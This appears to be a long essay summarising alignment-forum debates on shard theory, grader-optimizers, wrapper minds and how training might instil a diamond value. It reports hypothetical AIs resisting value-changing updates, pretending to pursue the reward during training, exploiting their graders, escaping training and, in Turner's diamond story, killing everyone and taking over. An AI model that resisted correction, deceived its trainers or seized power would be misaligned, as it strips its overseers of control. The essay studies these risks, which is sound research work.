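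A comment under *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* makes the same point with a mock error message from a program interrupted while grading every possible plan. According to the comment, the program evaluates the consequences of carrying out plan X, but never those of generating plans by method Y. An agent that evaluated its method would predict that an argmax over all plans returns a plan that fools the grader and has low expected value, so it would drop the method.

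Turner thinks an agent reflective enough to consider searching for flaws in its own values would probably also see that the search is pointless. He uses himself as an example. If he searched for the way of spending time with friends that his future self would rate highest, he predicts that he would end up daydreaming alone. He cares about his friends and dislikes that outcome, so he doesn't begin the search.

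Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the discussion, asked what an agent's judgement is supposed to be accurate about. He suggested that the agent is loyal to an idealized utility function, U, which its everyday evaluator, Eval, only approximates. When the agent uses Eval to assess the plan "search widely for whatever Eval rates highest", it can predict that the winner would probably score badly on U, so it rejects the plan. Turner liked this explanation but thought that people have no idealized function behind their ordinary values. On his account, an agent uses its present values to judge a plan's predicted results, including any changes to its own judgement.

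Turner doesn't claim that a reflective agent escapes the optimizer's curse. One correspondent told him that people have to live with the curse, since they can do no better than take the option that looks best. Turner replied that a small error differs from a maximal one, and that an agent with some understanding of its own judgement can favour plans it is less likely to misjudge.

Turner also answers an objection he imagines from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, that if getting smarter means considering more options, the curse should return as the AI improves itself. Turner replies that an AI that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that makes it deceive itself, because it would then make fewer diamonds, so it will refuse any upgrade that it can foresee having this effect.

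The reply depends on the AI's foresight, because reflection protects it only from errors it can predict. But Turner thinks much of the earlier theory assumed away even this protection. One version of the diamond problem on Arbital assumes an unreflective AI with unlimited computing power, to make the problem easier. Turner suspects these assumptions may make the problem impossible to solve, because they leave out the ability real agents use to avoid fooling themselves.

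### Value-child's first day at school

Some readers doubted that a mind like value-child's could exist. In response, Turner described in detail the boy's first day at school after his mother has implanted the values of hard work and good behaviour, an account he calls speculative. The boy is still attached to his friends and to video games.

He waves to his friends at school, and they come over and start talking about the game Fortnite. He cringes slightly. His world model predicts that the conversation will make him daydream about the game in class and learn less, and his new value for hard work responds to that prediction.

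His planning machinery then generates a plan that this value favours, to pay close attention in his first lesson, maths with Mr. Buck. But he predicts that he will still be distracted, and a learned habit makes him look for the reason. The main cause he finds is that he is standing next to friends who are talking about Fortnite.

Based on past experience, the world model had predicted that the boy would pay only token attention in maths. That no longer fits a boy who cares about working hard, so the model now predicts that he will try to concentrate. But he would still daydream about the game, and his wishes to work hard and to do well at school now both give him reasons not to stay with the group. Getting away becomes his immediate goal. He asks a boy called Steven about the third maths problem and starts walking.

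The boy notices almost none of this. He feels uncomfortable and finds himself looking for an excuse to leave. He never compares every possible way to spend the morning or asks which would make him feel most hard-working. He would probably give his plan a good rating if someone asked, but the rating is a side effect of his thinking, not the reason for it.

The account shows how such a mind could work, which helps readers who couldn't imagine one. It isn't evidence about whether training would produce such a mind, because the mother in the account implants the values by magic.

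### How training might produce a diamond value

Turner has a story about training in which an AI comes to care about diamonds while it is still fairly stupid and then protects that value as it becomes more intelligent. He published it before the essays on grader optimization.

The AI first learns to predict large amounts of data of several kinds, which should give it a concept of diamond close to the human one. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk up to diamonds because they want them. Finally, its trainers use reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever it goes near a diamond. Turner expects this to strengthen a simple influence, roughly "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it".

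The reward might instead teach the AI to approach anything shiny. To prevent this, the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the AI for approaching. Turner thinks this will work because it happens early. The AI doesn't yet know that it is in training, so it can't pretend to prefer diamonds in order to keep some other goal. He also thinks a few mistaken rewards would do little harm, because the AI can acquire other values as long as the one for diamonds is strong.

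The tasks then get harder, so the AI has to win a game of chess or get through a maze before it reaches a diamond. Each task strengthens other skills and values, but diamonds are present at every reward, so the diamond value should grow the most. The trainers also offer gambles. They penalize the AI for taking two guaranteed diamonds and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. This teaches it to care about the expected number of diamonds.

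In time the AI understands its own training and realizes that further updates could weaken its interest in diamonds, which would lead it to make fewer of them. To prevent this, it tests changes on an isolated copy of itself and goes back to an earlier version if its values start to drift. It also kills everyone and takes over the world. Turner counts this outcome as a success because he chose diamonds to test whether an AI can keep an intended value, not whether that value is good for people. By the end, the AI has merged its values into one stable utility function, a detail that later became important in the dispute about wrapper minds.

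Almost all of this is speculative, including the central guess that the rewards will produce a lasting value for diamonds in particular. He writes that he made up many of the details, that many will prove wrong and that he doesn't regard this as the likeliest route to AGI. He lists five open questions:

- Does shard theory broadly describe how AI systems come to have values?
- Will the AI form the right concept of diamond?
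- Will training attach a strong value to that concept?
- Will the value apply widely enough, and connect to the AI's understanding of itself, so that other values can't remove it?
- Will the value survive a sudden change in how the AI sees itself, such as the discovery that it is software on a server farm and not a robot?

Turner thinks researchers could investigate the questions about the concept and the initial value by looking inside present-day networks early in training. Whether the value would survive competition with other values is harder to answer, and he says this probably requires a better theory of how values form.

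*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a critique of the story, suggests that the AI could end up with subgoals about glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, or being near diamonds, rather than about diamonds existing. A defender of the story asked why these would replace a diamond value rather than exist alongside it. The defender agreed that getting the diamond value to form properly is hard, and that this is a primary way the story could go wrong. But they thought fairly simple interventions would plausibly solve the problem, and regarded it as a research question rather than a fatal flaw.

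### Stumbling on errors and seeking them

Even an agent with exactly the intended values can make a disastrous mistake. The commenter tailcalled described to Turner how value-child might die. The boy reads popular neuroscience and learns that surgeons can treat some conditions by operating on the brain. He now believes that one reason he gets distracted in class is that nobody has operated on him to make him more hardworking. He asks a friend to do the surgery, and it kills him.

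Turner agreed that this could happen. Value-child has badly overrated a plan, which is the same kind of error that grader-optimizers exploit. But in Turner's terms, he stumbled on the error while trying to work hard and didn't seek it out. If he had known what the operation would do, he would have turned it down. Evaluation-child would still want a plan that fooled his model of his mother after learning that it involved no schoolwork.

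Suppose one plan in a million would fool an agent's values. An agent that considers a hundred plans at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across one. An agent that searches for such a plan and understands how its own judgement works may find one almost every time. If both agents learn more about their own minds, the first can use that knowledge to avoid being fooled, while the second can use it to find plans that fool it.

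But Turner concedes that an opponent who controlled value-child's observations and wanted him to work as little as possible would probably fool him.

The opponent can also be inside the agent. Turner gives the example of a person whose liking for luxury goods leads them to consider buying a golden laptop. Their plan stresses that the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help people, because an appeal to altruism makes the purchase more likely. He notes that in humans this is usually called motivated reasoning.

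The golden laptop complicates Turner's claim that values direct the search and are not its target. The claim may hold for the person's values as a whole, but another of their values directs a search that targets their altruism. This is a small version of the conflict between actor and grader that Turner wants designers to avoid. He expects it to disappear once an agent is intelligent enough to reach a bargain among its values. A less intelligent agent would have no such bargain, and in his diamond story the AI goes through most of its training before reaching one.

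## The case that direct values face the same problem

Value-child has exactly the values his mother wanted because the parable is written that way. Rohin Shah agreed with Turner that an agent motivated by evaluations may try to trick its evaluator, but he asked how value-child got his values. A real mother would have to teach her son, and she might end up with what Shah calls *almost-value-child*, who values doing challenging things that require hard work. He enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He values something slightly different from what his mother intended, even though he isn't trying to fool anyone.

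### Values that come out slightly wrong

Shah argued that whatever happens inside a capable AI system, the plans it carries out are a very unusual selection from all those available, and its designers want that selection to be based on good outcomes. In nearly every proposal that Shah thinks has a chance of helping, people supply information about what is good, and this information influences which plans the AI selects. This process can always go wrong. When it does, a grader-optimizer tricks its evaluator, while a values-executor uses all its ability to pursue the wrong thing. Shah complained that Turner had described the danger of a tricked evaluator but ignored that of a wrong value, and so hadn't shown that either kind of agent was better.

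Turner replied that an agent doesn't need perfect values. As with the candy rules, a diamond AI could lose one of its smaller influences and still create a universe that contains diamonds. Turner also imagined having a value that controlled all his decisions whenever he saw one particular QR code and had no effect the rest of the time. He thought his life would probably turn out much the same, and he expected this to be true of an AI too. He found Shah's argument about selection too vague and wanted an explanation of how an imperfect value leads to disaster.

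Shah gave Turner two examples of how training could produce a wrong value. In the first, the AI tries a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, and the trainers reward it because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds. The AI now has a shard that favours plans for producing pictures. In the second, the trainers reward the AI when it has been thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". The plan did produce diamonds, so the reward seemed correct, but the AI comes to value pretty, transparent rocks and later fills the universe with clear quartz. In the candy example, a person's value lost a small part but still pointed at candy, whereas in these cases the value is intact and points at something else. Turner had written that values are the things that optimize hard, and Shah answered that this is why a wrong value would be so dangerous.

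A commenter in a related thread made a similar point about reflection. In this example, the designers can't specify diamonds perfectly, and their AI ends up valuing both diamonds and "Liemonds", fakes that it counts as real diamonds. The AI is deciding whether to simulate other, possibly hostile superintelligences, research how to make diamonds, or research how to make Liemonds. Because it is reflective, it rejects the simulation, as Turner predicts. It then notices that Liemonds take less energy to make. If the energy needed for one diamond would make a thousand Liemonds, its values favour Liemonds by a thousand to one, so it fills the universe with them and is perfectly satisfied.

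Turner argues in a footnote to *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* that an agent whose values differ from a human's isn't necessarily searching for plans that its values overrate from the human's point of view. If his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't searching for drinks that the child rates higher than he does. Turner accepts that an AI that values paperclips would look for plans that are systematically bad for people. But he attributes this to the AI's reasons for taking power away from people, and says that it wouldn't be an optimizer's curse problem in any case.

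Turner is right that the mechanism is different. The Liemond AI would reject a plan it expected to deceive it about how many Liemonds it had, while evaluation-child welcomes a plan that deceives his model of his mother. But both would disappoint designers who wanted diamonds. Shah's objection therefore doesn't undermine Turner's distinction, but it refutes the inference that an agent is safe once its values act directly on its choices.

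Turner conceded some of this himself. When a reader asked what happens if the diamond shard assesses some consequences differently from us, Turner answered that the agent becomes more likely to take the plan, just as it would if the assessments agreed. Another reader doubted that an AI's behaviour changes smoothly as its shards change, and worried that strengthening a candy value might abruptly make "kill all humans, take their candy" look attractive. Turner expected such abrupt shifts and called them a key source of danger, but he thought many changes would not cause one, and he wanted to learn which do.

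### Whether a grader adds a second problem

Foster thought that Shah had combined the question of how the intended agent thinks with the question of how designers get it to think that way. Turner's essays were about the intended agent's thinking, and designers have to solve the training problem whichever agent they choose. Shah agreed about what the essays covered, but since the outcome depends on both the agent's thinking and its training, he would have accepted only the weaker conclusion that grader optimization has some problems and might still be the best approach.

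One commenter defended Turner by treating the difficulties as a sum:

difficulty with direct values = d(instilling)

difficulty with a grader = d(instilling) + d(evaluating)

If neither term can be negative, using a grader is never easier. According to Foster, to get diamonds from a grader-optimizer, designers have to make the AI care about the grader's marks and also find a grader it can't exploit. To get diamonds from a values-executor, they only have to make it care about diamonds. Each AI needs a correct concept of what it is aiming at, but Foster saw no particular reason why "diamond" would be harder to learn than "the grader". The values-executor's judgement doesn't have to be impossible to fool. Someone might trick it into accepting cubic zirconia as diamonds, but it would want to get better at telling them apart.

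Shah replied that both difficulties arise because people find it hard to evaluate an AI's plans accurately. Trainers who can't tell pictures from diamonds will reward the wrong plans and instil the wrong value. To instil the right one, they need accurate evaluation, which also gives them a robust grader. On this view, d(evaluating) is close to zero for anyone who has already dealt with d(instilling). Shah admitted that the argument was loose. For example, an 80% solution to evaluation might be good enough for instilling values, while a grader-optimizer might need one better than 99%.

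The two approaches can still differ substantially. The trainers only have to judge the plans the AI tries while it is learning, but a grader-optimizer's grader has to withstand the plans the AI can find later, when it is more capable and has a reason to look for flaws. Suppose the trainers would be fooled by one in a million of the plans the AI tries during training. Over a thousand training episodes, they have about a 0.1% chance of rewarding such a plan, whereas a capable grader-optimizer would search for one. But if the trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones every week, the value could come out wrong even though nobody was trying to fool them.

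Foster also proposed recasting the underlying problem as one of understanding the internal reasons for a model's decisions. Trainers who understood those reasons could see which thoughts they were reinforcing, even if the resulting plans were too complex for them to judge. Shah was happy to count this as accurate evaluation. By the end, Foster still considered values-executors more promising on balance but agreed that this wasn't obvious. Shah also thought that a sufficiently competent grader could resist being tricked, and said that the two of them had basically converged.

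### The loop in Turner's pseudocode

Shah also questioned whether Turner's alternative really differed from what he was criticizing. Turner had included some preliminary code for an agent like value-child in an appendix. It works roughly like this:

1. Start with a plan to do nothing. The world model predicts the consequences, and the diamond shard returns a number for them.
2. Ask a generative model, the part of the agent that comes up with ideas, for five changes to the plan.
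3. Take the changes one at a time. Predict the consequences of the changed plan and have the diamond shard score them.
4. As soon as a change scores higher than the current plan, adopt it and ask for more changes.
5. When the generative model can't find any further improvement, carry out the plan.

Suppose doing nothing yields no diamonds and the first suggestion, buying a press, yields 600. The agent adopts it without checking whether the fourth suggestion would have yielded 2,000. It then considers changes to the plan of buying a press. This differs greatly from argmax over all possible plans, because the agent considers only the ideas that occur to it and accepts the first one that helps. The finished plan can also include further planning by another method, such as research into better ways of making diamonds.

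The code surprised Shah, who thought it described a completely standard planner, which he would have expected Turner to call a grader-optimizer. The part that proposes and adopts changes looks like an actor, the diamond shard, applied to predicted consequences, looks like a grader, and the changes seem to serve only to raise the grader's output. Shah asked why, if the loop is a grader-optimizer, it isn't an example of one that could plausibly work. If it isn't a grader-optimizer, he asked, what would Turner have to change to make it one?

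Turner answered that a grader-optimizer would have a diamond-shard-shard in place of the diamond shard. He later preferred the name "diamondGraderShard", since what it values is only a grader, which doesn't influence decisions itself. In Shah's code version, the diamond shard queries the world model for the number of diamonds, while the replacement queries it for the diamond grader's output. If someone suggests filling a warehouse with cut glass to impress gemmologists who work from photographs, the original code predicts no diamonds and rejects the idea, while the altered code predicts a high grade and adopts it.

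Shah agreed that the two programs could behave differently, but he didn't see why the altered one had to fail. The rest of the planner is the same, so it searches no harder for ways to fool anyone. If the grader evaluates each plan carefully and gives low marks to any that would lead to it being tricked, the altered program might make plenty of diamonds. Shah concluded that Turner was relying on a prediction that the grader would be very bad at detecting tricks.

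Turner replied that the rest of the planner would not be the same, and apologized for having suggested that changing one shard was enough. A diamondGraderShard exists because training rewarded the agent for high marks from the grader, and the same training would have taught its generative model to suggest plans for studying the grader. An agent trained on diamonds might happen on a plan that fooled its diamond shard, but it would have had no practice at attacking its own judgement.

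Shah accepted all this but didn't see how it helped Turner's conclusion. If the two agents differ because of the rewards they received in the past, anyone arguing that one is safer has to discuss those rewards. Turner had left them out and compared only the agents' motives. So the reply strengthens the claim that the agents differ, but it also brings back Shah's original question of how anyone would give an AI the right rewards.

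The loop also protects the agent only from errors its world model can predict. Suppose a dealer offers imitation stones so good that the world model classifies them as diamonds. The diamond shard gives the purchase a high score and the loop adopts it. If the imitations would fool the gemmologists too, the grader-optimizer would make the same purchase. The two agents behave differently in the case of the warehouse of glass because the world model distinguishes glass from diamond.

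### Looking for a definition

Turner tried to explain the difference by comparing the loop to gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. Each step of gradient descent changes the network slightly in the direction that most reduces its *loss*, a measure of its errors, but the method doesn't reliably find the lowest loss the network could achieve. Quintin Pope's evidence for this was that a small language model can reach a lower loss by learning from a larger model than by training directly. Turner argued that improving a plan's score step by step is likewise very different from picking the plan with the highest possible score. Shah didn't dispute the facts but couldn't see what conclusion they changed. The comparison shows that the loop is a weak search for high scores, but not whether the agent wants high scores.

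Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction he wanted to draw, and that he had been giving examples for this reason. Shah listed three requirements that a definition would have to meet to support Turner's advice to designers:

- It includes systems that could plausibly result from several existing alignment proposals. These are approval-directed agents, which choose the actions an overseer would rate most highly; iterated amplification, which uses AI help to build stronger and stronger overseers; debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge; and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems.
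- It excludes Turner's loop.
- It implies a high probability of disaster, for a reason that doesn't apply to values-executors as well.

Turner first tried defining a grader-optimizer as an agent that decides primarily on the basis of some evaluating module's outputs and tries to make them as high as possible. This includes approval-directed agents, but it seems to include the loop too, since the loop adopts a change only if the diamond shard's output goes up. He also suggested that a grader-optimizer's planning optimizes *against* its grader. If this means raising the grader's output, it again seems to include the loop. If it means looking for the grader's errors, it excludes the loop, but it also excludes an approval-directed agent that honestly proposes whatever it expects the overseer to like.

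Turner's remaining suggestion is the most successful of the three. On this definition, a grader-optimizer makes plans about what the grader would output, while other agents only use the grader to favour or reject a plan. This distinguishes the loop, which estimates how many diamonds there would be and never how the diamond shard would evaluate them, from an approval-directed agent, which does predict what its overseer would say. But the definition doesn't imply disaster, because the overseer might be hard to fool. To meet Shah's third requirement, Turner would have to add his separate claim that people won't build a secure grader.

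Shah considered two definitions of his own. Under the first, an agent is a grader-optimizer if its planner models the grader. He saw that this was too broad, because Turner expects a reflective values-executor to model its own judgement to protect it. Under the second, the grader has to be "complicit", meaning that it would approve of a plan to trick the evaluator. This excludes the loop, because the diamond shard would reject such a plan. But a sensible overseer would reject it too, so the definition doesn't settle whether approval-directed agents count. Turner disagreed with the second definition for a different reason. He argued that a diamondGraderShard would be tricking the diamond grader, which doesn't help make the decision, rather than itself.

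None of these definitions meets all three requirements, and Turner's position makes the first requirement hard to meet. He agreed with Shah that iterated amplification and debate would produce agents with direct goals. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, he rejects amplification only when the trained agent is supposed to want the overseer's ratings for their own sake. He also expects adversarial inputs to be a fairly mild problem for an approval-directed agent with very few available actions. A definition that matched his view would therefore leave out many of the systems Shah wanted it to include.

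Without a definition, it is unclear which alignment proposals Turner's argument covers, and this weakens his case against particular ones. The distinction itself still holds, because the agent that fills a warehouse with glass differs from the agent that refuses to, even if nobody can confidently classify some other agents.

### Choosing what seems good and wanting it to seem good

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought Turner was switching between two descriptions of an agent. In one, part of the agent lists plans and another part grades them. Byrnes thinks people work this way, and that the human grader is roughly the feeling that something is a good idea. Saying that people choose the plans their grader favours is then almost a tautology, like saying that people do what they feel motivated to do. He suggested that nobody could imagine, through introspection, what it would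 be like for this to be false.

In the other description, the agent's world model also includes the grader itself, and the agent favours plans for getting a high grade. Byrnes compares such an agent to a hedonist, who thinks about how to have very positive feelings about their own thoughts and does whatever will produce those feelings. Not everyone is a hedonist in this sense. Someone who visits a sick friend because it feels like the right thing to do fits only the first description, while someone who visits in order to enjoy feeling good about it fits both.

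Byrnes explained the difference by where an agent's goals are on its map of the world. They can be in the part that represents diamonds, or in the part that represents the agent's own evaluator giving a high score. The agent grades its plans in both cases. He added that powerful reinforcement learning might, but wouldn't necessarily, turn an agent that merely grades plans into one that wants high grades.

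Turner wrote that he kept expecting to find a disagreement and didn't really find one. He wasn't telling designers to avoid training an AI that grades its plans. This agreement resolves most of the dispute about the loop, which grades plans but has a goal defined on the part of the map that represents diamonds. It also narrows Turner's argument, because having a grader and preferring high-scoring plans is no longer evidence that an agent will try to fool itself. His case against argmax has to rest on the size of the search rather than on what the agent wants.

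Byrnes had other objections that the map doesn't address. He suspected that Turner's real complaint was about simple graders that never get updated, judge plans only by their consequences and have to handle a huge range of outlandish plans. A more complicated grader could be as tolerant of damage as Turner's candy value. For example, it might compare each plan with a billion patterns and take a weighted average of their grades, so deleting a few patterns would make little difference.

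He also thought that giving the AI direct values only hides the conflict between the AI and its designer. Both want diamonds, but their concepts of a diamond may differ. If they do, the AI may find what it considers a great new way to make diamonds, and the designer will think it has exploited a loophole. Someone who looks only at the AI won't see this conflict, because that leaves out the designer.

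After talking to Byrnes, Turner decided that his unclear writing had caused the apparent disagreement, and he added the December note on what "grader optimization" means. The note clears up the confusion over graders but doesn't remove the offstage conflict, which is another version of Shah's worry about almost-value-child.

### Does a grader-optimizer work against itself?

Foster took Turner and Baker's appeal to the non-adversarial principle to mean that grader optimization is irrational even from the agent's own point of view, so that even an unaligned agent should give it up on reflection. Shah disagreed, because an agent that can't question its grader just wants a high output from it. AIXI gets its reward from outside, and Shah didn't think it would do better by its own standards if it stopped pursuing that reward. The same goes for the version of Bill who only wants to believe that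 he has diamonds, which Shah considered a perfectly coherent goal. This Bill might even study consciousness before putting electrodes in his brain, to make sure that he would still be the one enjoying the belief.

Shah argued that if an agent can question its grader, an agent with direct values can question its values too. Suppose the diamond AI finds a way to save energy that leaves some impurities in its stones. It has fleets of factories, so even a 0.001% improvement in efficiency matters a lot, and it spends time working out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. One could describe this as a search for errors in its concept of diamonds, and the AI has to defend the concept against those errors. Turner replied that the values-executor would still only stumble on such errors, while a grader-optimizer would seek them out.

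Turner also clarified that he meant the conflict between the AI and the people who design its grader. Shah thought direct values involved the same conflict, because the designers try to make the AI's values match their own while the AI looks for things that score well on its values and badly on theirs.

Foster objected that an AI with slightly wrong values has no particular wish to do things that people dislike. It is just as willing to do something that both it and people value, and it has no incentive to let its values drift further from people's. A grader-optimizer, he argued, wants to manipulate its grader even when everything goes according to plan. Shah replied by replacing the values in Foster's description with a grader's evaluations and asking which part was now false. Shah argued that a grader-optimizer has no special preference for fake diamonds either, and will accept a high mark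 for real ones. Shah added that if everything went according to plan, the grader would be perfect and the AI couldn't manipulate it.

Shah's objection defeats the claim that a grader-optimizer must work against its own interests. Turner's remaining argument is about the designers' interests. A values-executor with the aim its designers intended will help them look for mistakes in its plans, whereas a grader-optimizer built as intended will help them only where the grader rewards it for doing so. Foster pointed out that for a grader-optimizer to help, some plan that makes the grader more secure would have to score higher than every plan that tricks it.

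#### What makes a judgement mistaken

Turner's own account requires an agent to recognize that its judgement can be wrong. But wrong compared with what? Hebbar's answer was the idealized utility function, U, which the agent's everyday evaluator, Eval, only approximates. This also explains why an agent would want better judgement. If Eval concludes that a new evaluator, Eval′, would approximate U more closely, it will give a high rating to the plan of replacing itself:

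Eval(replace Eval with Eval′) > Eval(keep Eval)

One participant found this tempting but didn't know what their own idealized utility function was. A common candidate is *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what someone would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The participant had first read about it in a blog post, and wondered what they had been trying to approximate before then. They might also later decide it was a bad idea, which would be odd if it had been their standard all along.

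Turner thinks that people have no such function, and wrote that it is "shards all the way down, and all the way up". On his account, the diamond AI judges a way of thinking by how many diamonds it predicts that thinking would produce.

This works well for mistakes about how to get diamonds, but less well for mistakes about what counts as one. If the AI is unsure whether a stone with a few impurities is a diamond, it can't decide by predicting how many diamonds each answer would lead to, because the count depends on the answer. The Liemond AI has a similar problem, since none of its values excludes Liemonds. Hebbar's U would provide a standard for correcting such mistakes, but only if the agent had the right U. His question shows that reflection may not correct a value that was wrong from the start, but it doesn't defeat Turner's claim that reflective agents avoid foreseeable self-deception.

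### Dangerous ideas that nobody was looking for

People are Turner's main evidence that agents can plan without fooling themselves. Wei Dai objected that people do roughly what Turner recommends, considering only some of the available plans and avoiding thoughts that seem dangerous, yet they still fall for scams, join cults and invent crazy ideologies. He asked whether someone who has ruled out most of the possible plans isn't still taking the argmax over the rest, with some risk of finding an adversarial plan among them.

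Turner didn't think argmax was a good description of how he plans. He said he usually considers at most three plans at a time, and that most of his planning happens in the habits of thought that bring those plans to mind. He also pointed out that most of Dai's examples involve an adversary who shapes ideas to win over victims, so those examples aren't cases of people deceiving themselves while pursuing their own goals.

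Dai accepted this for some cases, and suggested Scientology as a possible example. But he thought many crazy religions, ideologies and philosophies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner said this made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had supposed. He also suggested that major religions might have become persuasive by competing for believers, without anyone designing them to be. But he didn't think any of this affected his original point, that anyone who builds a grader-optimizer or an exhaustive planner will have to deal with the most dangerous inputs.

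One of the cases Dai recommended was Heaven's Gate, a religious group. In 1997, 39 of its members killed themselves because they believed they would leave Earth on a spacecraft. Turner had written that he might occasionally make a serious mistake because of the optimizer's curse, but that he didn't expect to literally die from one. He is probably right about himself, and most people never make a mistake that bad. But the members of Heaven's Gate could make one just by being badly wrong about what would happen, without wanting a high evaluation for its own sake.

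Dai countered that Turner's alternative might be unsafe for the same reason people are. If shard theory is right, people are agents made of shards, and they have human values. They are still unsafe, partly because they come up with dangerous ideas while pursuing their goals. Such ideas are common enough that, across a whole society, people find them often even with limited searching. An AI as capable as a society might have to search as much as one does. A higher proportion of the ideas it considers might also be dangerous, especially when it thinks about matters unlike anything in its training.

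Dai's argument is compatible with Turner's point about grader-optimizers and exhaustive planners, and with the distinction between stumbling on an error and seeking one out. But it weakens Turner's further claim that smart, reflective agents will remain unlikely to make such errors. An agent may want to avoid being fooled and still lack the knowledge to tell which ideas would fool it. Dai proposed working out what correct reasoning is, so that people and AI systems could safely consider any thought, or at least systematically understand which thoughts are dangerous.

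## Does the argument show that wrapper minds will not form?

Turner thinks that wrapper minds are extremely unlikely ever to exist, as he wrote in a comment under nostalgebraist's second post. His argument about graders might look like the reason, since wrapper minds and grader-optimizers can both sound like machines for maximizing a fixed function. But people who expect wrapper minds may be predicting any of four things:

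- Training will produce an agent with one fixed goal.
- An agent with many values will later turn itself into an agent with one fixed goal.
- An agent with many values will build a wrapper mind as a separate system.
- A very capable agent will choose its plans by argmax over all possible plans.

The grader argument is directly relevant to the prediction about argmax. If an exhaustive search returns plans that exploit the agent's own evaluator, an agent that foresees this has a reason to search differently. The argument also gives an agent a reason to be careful about reducing its values to a formula, or building another mind to maximize one, because a powerful search could exploit any mistake in the formula. It is irrelevant to how many goals training produces and whether those goals can change.

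A wrapper mind can plan exactly as Turner recommends. If its unalterable goal is to make diamonds, it wants diamonds rather than high marks for its diamond plans, so it has no reason to fill a warehouse with glass to impress gemmologists. It can use the loop in Turner's appendix, which considers a few ideas at a time, and it can avoid thoughts that it expects to mislead it, since it would end up with fewer diamonds if misled. Turner's own story about training ends with a similar AI, which has merged its values into one stable utility function.

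A wrapper mind therefore need not be a grader-optimizer, and Turner's prediction that wrapper minds won't arise needs support from somewhere else.

### Why expect a fixed goal at all?

Nostalgebraist's main evidence is the human mind. Alignment researchers often treat the human leap in ability over other apes as a model for what AGI might do. According to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, humans made this leap without a fixed goal controlling everything else, and there is no reason to think they are closer to having one than other apes are. People can use abilities such as planning for whatever they want at the time.

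Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called planning across different areas of life a critical part of human intelligence. In his example, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which brings prize money, which pays for a rental car to fetch milk. Nostalgebraist can reason like this too, but does so for one purpose at a time, without a master plan for the whole world. An AGI might also have this ability without a master plan.

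Another common argument is that agents protect their goals. A commenter illustrated it with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer because he doesn't want anyone to be killed. Nostalgebraist agrees that a wrapper mind would refuse changes to its goal. But this only explains why the wrapper structure would last once it existed.

Nostalgebraist's second post adds some evidence from machine learning. As of 2022, trained models generally didn't seem to be wrapper minds, and people had built the rare exceptions that way on purpose. One was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its neural network runs inside a search procedure aimed at winning, but also plays well without the search.

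The same post argues that human values have to be revisable because they are about things in the world, and people's understanding of the world changes. A child who loves spaceships at eight might love astronautical engineering at eighteen and, after a change of course, the theory of spin glasses (a kind of disordered magnet) at thirty. The eight-year-old doesn't have to understand any of this in advance. A wrapper mind, as nostalgebraist describes it, would have the thirty-year-old's abilities but use them forever to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

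Turner agreed with much of this. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, had set out the standard reasons for expecting wrapper minds, and Turner pressed him for evidence. He asked why consistent decisions should imply a wrapper mind. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody had ever observed training produce a single goal that was active in every situation, and he offered to bet on what researchers would find inside trained models.

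Humans are good evidence that an agent can reach human-level intelligence without a wrapper. They are weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it could edit its own mind, which people can hardly do. An agent without a wrapper is also not necessarily reasonable. Nostalgebraist hoped for an AGI that was morally uncertain and open to persuasion, but the commenter Donald Hobson pointed out that almost no agents with changeable goals have those traits. For example, one might maximize paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, then maximize staples.

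### Whether varied training favours an explicit goal

Ruthenis's case that training pushes agents towards the wrapper structure is about "greedy" training processes, which make whatever small change improves the agent's performance now. An arithmetic calculator does well without representing what the process rewards (R), and in a more complicated setting a collection of shards might add up to a good substitute for R. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that if training keeps moving the agent into very different and unfamiliar environments, any substitute will fail to match R in at least one of them, training will then correct the agent, and only an agent that explicitly represents and pursues R will need no correction.

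The essay also explains why the agent would end up pursuing nothing but R. Some environments give it barely enough resources to succeed. If a task needs 95 of its 100 units of fuel, an agent that spends ten on some other interest will fail, and training will weaken that interest. After enough tasks like this, the agent should have few goals left besides R. Ruthenis expects training to move agents in this direction, but not necessarily all the way, as happened with humans.

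Foster replied that the essay conflates two questions, how an agent is organized and what it wants. A wrapper mind that wants X rather than R could work out what the training process rewards and supply it for as long as necessary. It would perform as well as an agent that wants R, so the training process couldn't distinguish them. Ruthenis answered that such an agent in effect pursues R, except in situations where it would stop pretending, and that more varied training leaves fewer of those situations. Foster thought this didn't address the main difficulty, which is that training can cover only a tiny part of the situations an agent might meet, and an agent that wants X will do its best to get X in the rest.

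This objection is about the goal, since the agent is a wrapper mind whether it wants R or X. Foster's objection about structure is that good performance in training doesn't show how an agent makes decisions. Agents that make decisions in different ways can perform identically in training and then behave differently in a new situation. If Ruthenis is only claiming that trained agents will act as though they want R, the claim isn't about wrapper minds.

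Foster also suspected that the argument was true by definition. If a highly competent agent came out of training with some other goal, Ruthenis could always say that the environments hadn't been varied enough. Besides, an agent could avoid correction without wanting R, by ceasing to try new behaviour, avoiding rewards, or breaking out of the training process.

#### A generator of new habits

Ruthenis then offered a different version of the argument, about an environment so varied that an agent can't store enough learned habits to handle it. The agent has to invent new habits as it goes along, so training must build a generator of habits inside it. Training will favour a generator whose habits serve R, and it must be able to overrule older habits that have stopped working. Ruthenis thinks this ability to cope with unfamiliar situations is more or less what general intelligence is, so any training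 process that yields an AGI will have built such a generator.

Foster agreed that a capable agent needs to adapt in this way but disagreed that the generator must control the agent. The agent's shards could use the generator when the agent encounters something unfamiliar, store the habits it produces, and continue to guide the agent's behavior. Human planning seems to work like this. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet they can plan for almost any purpose.

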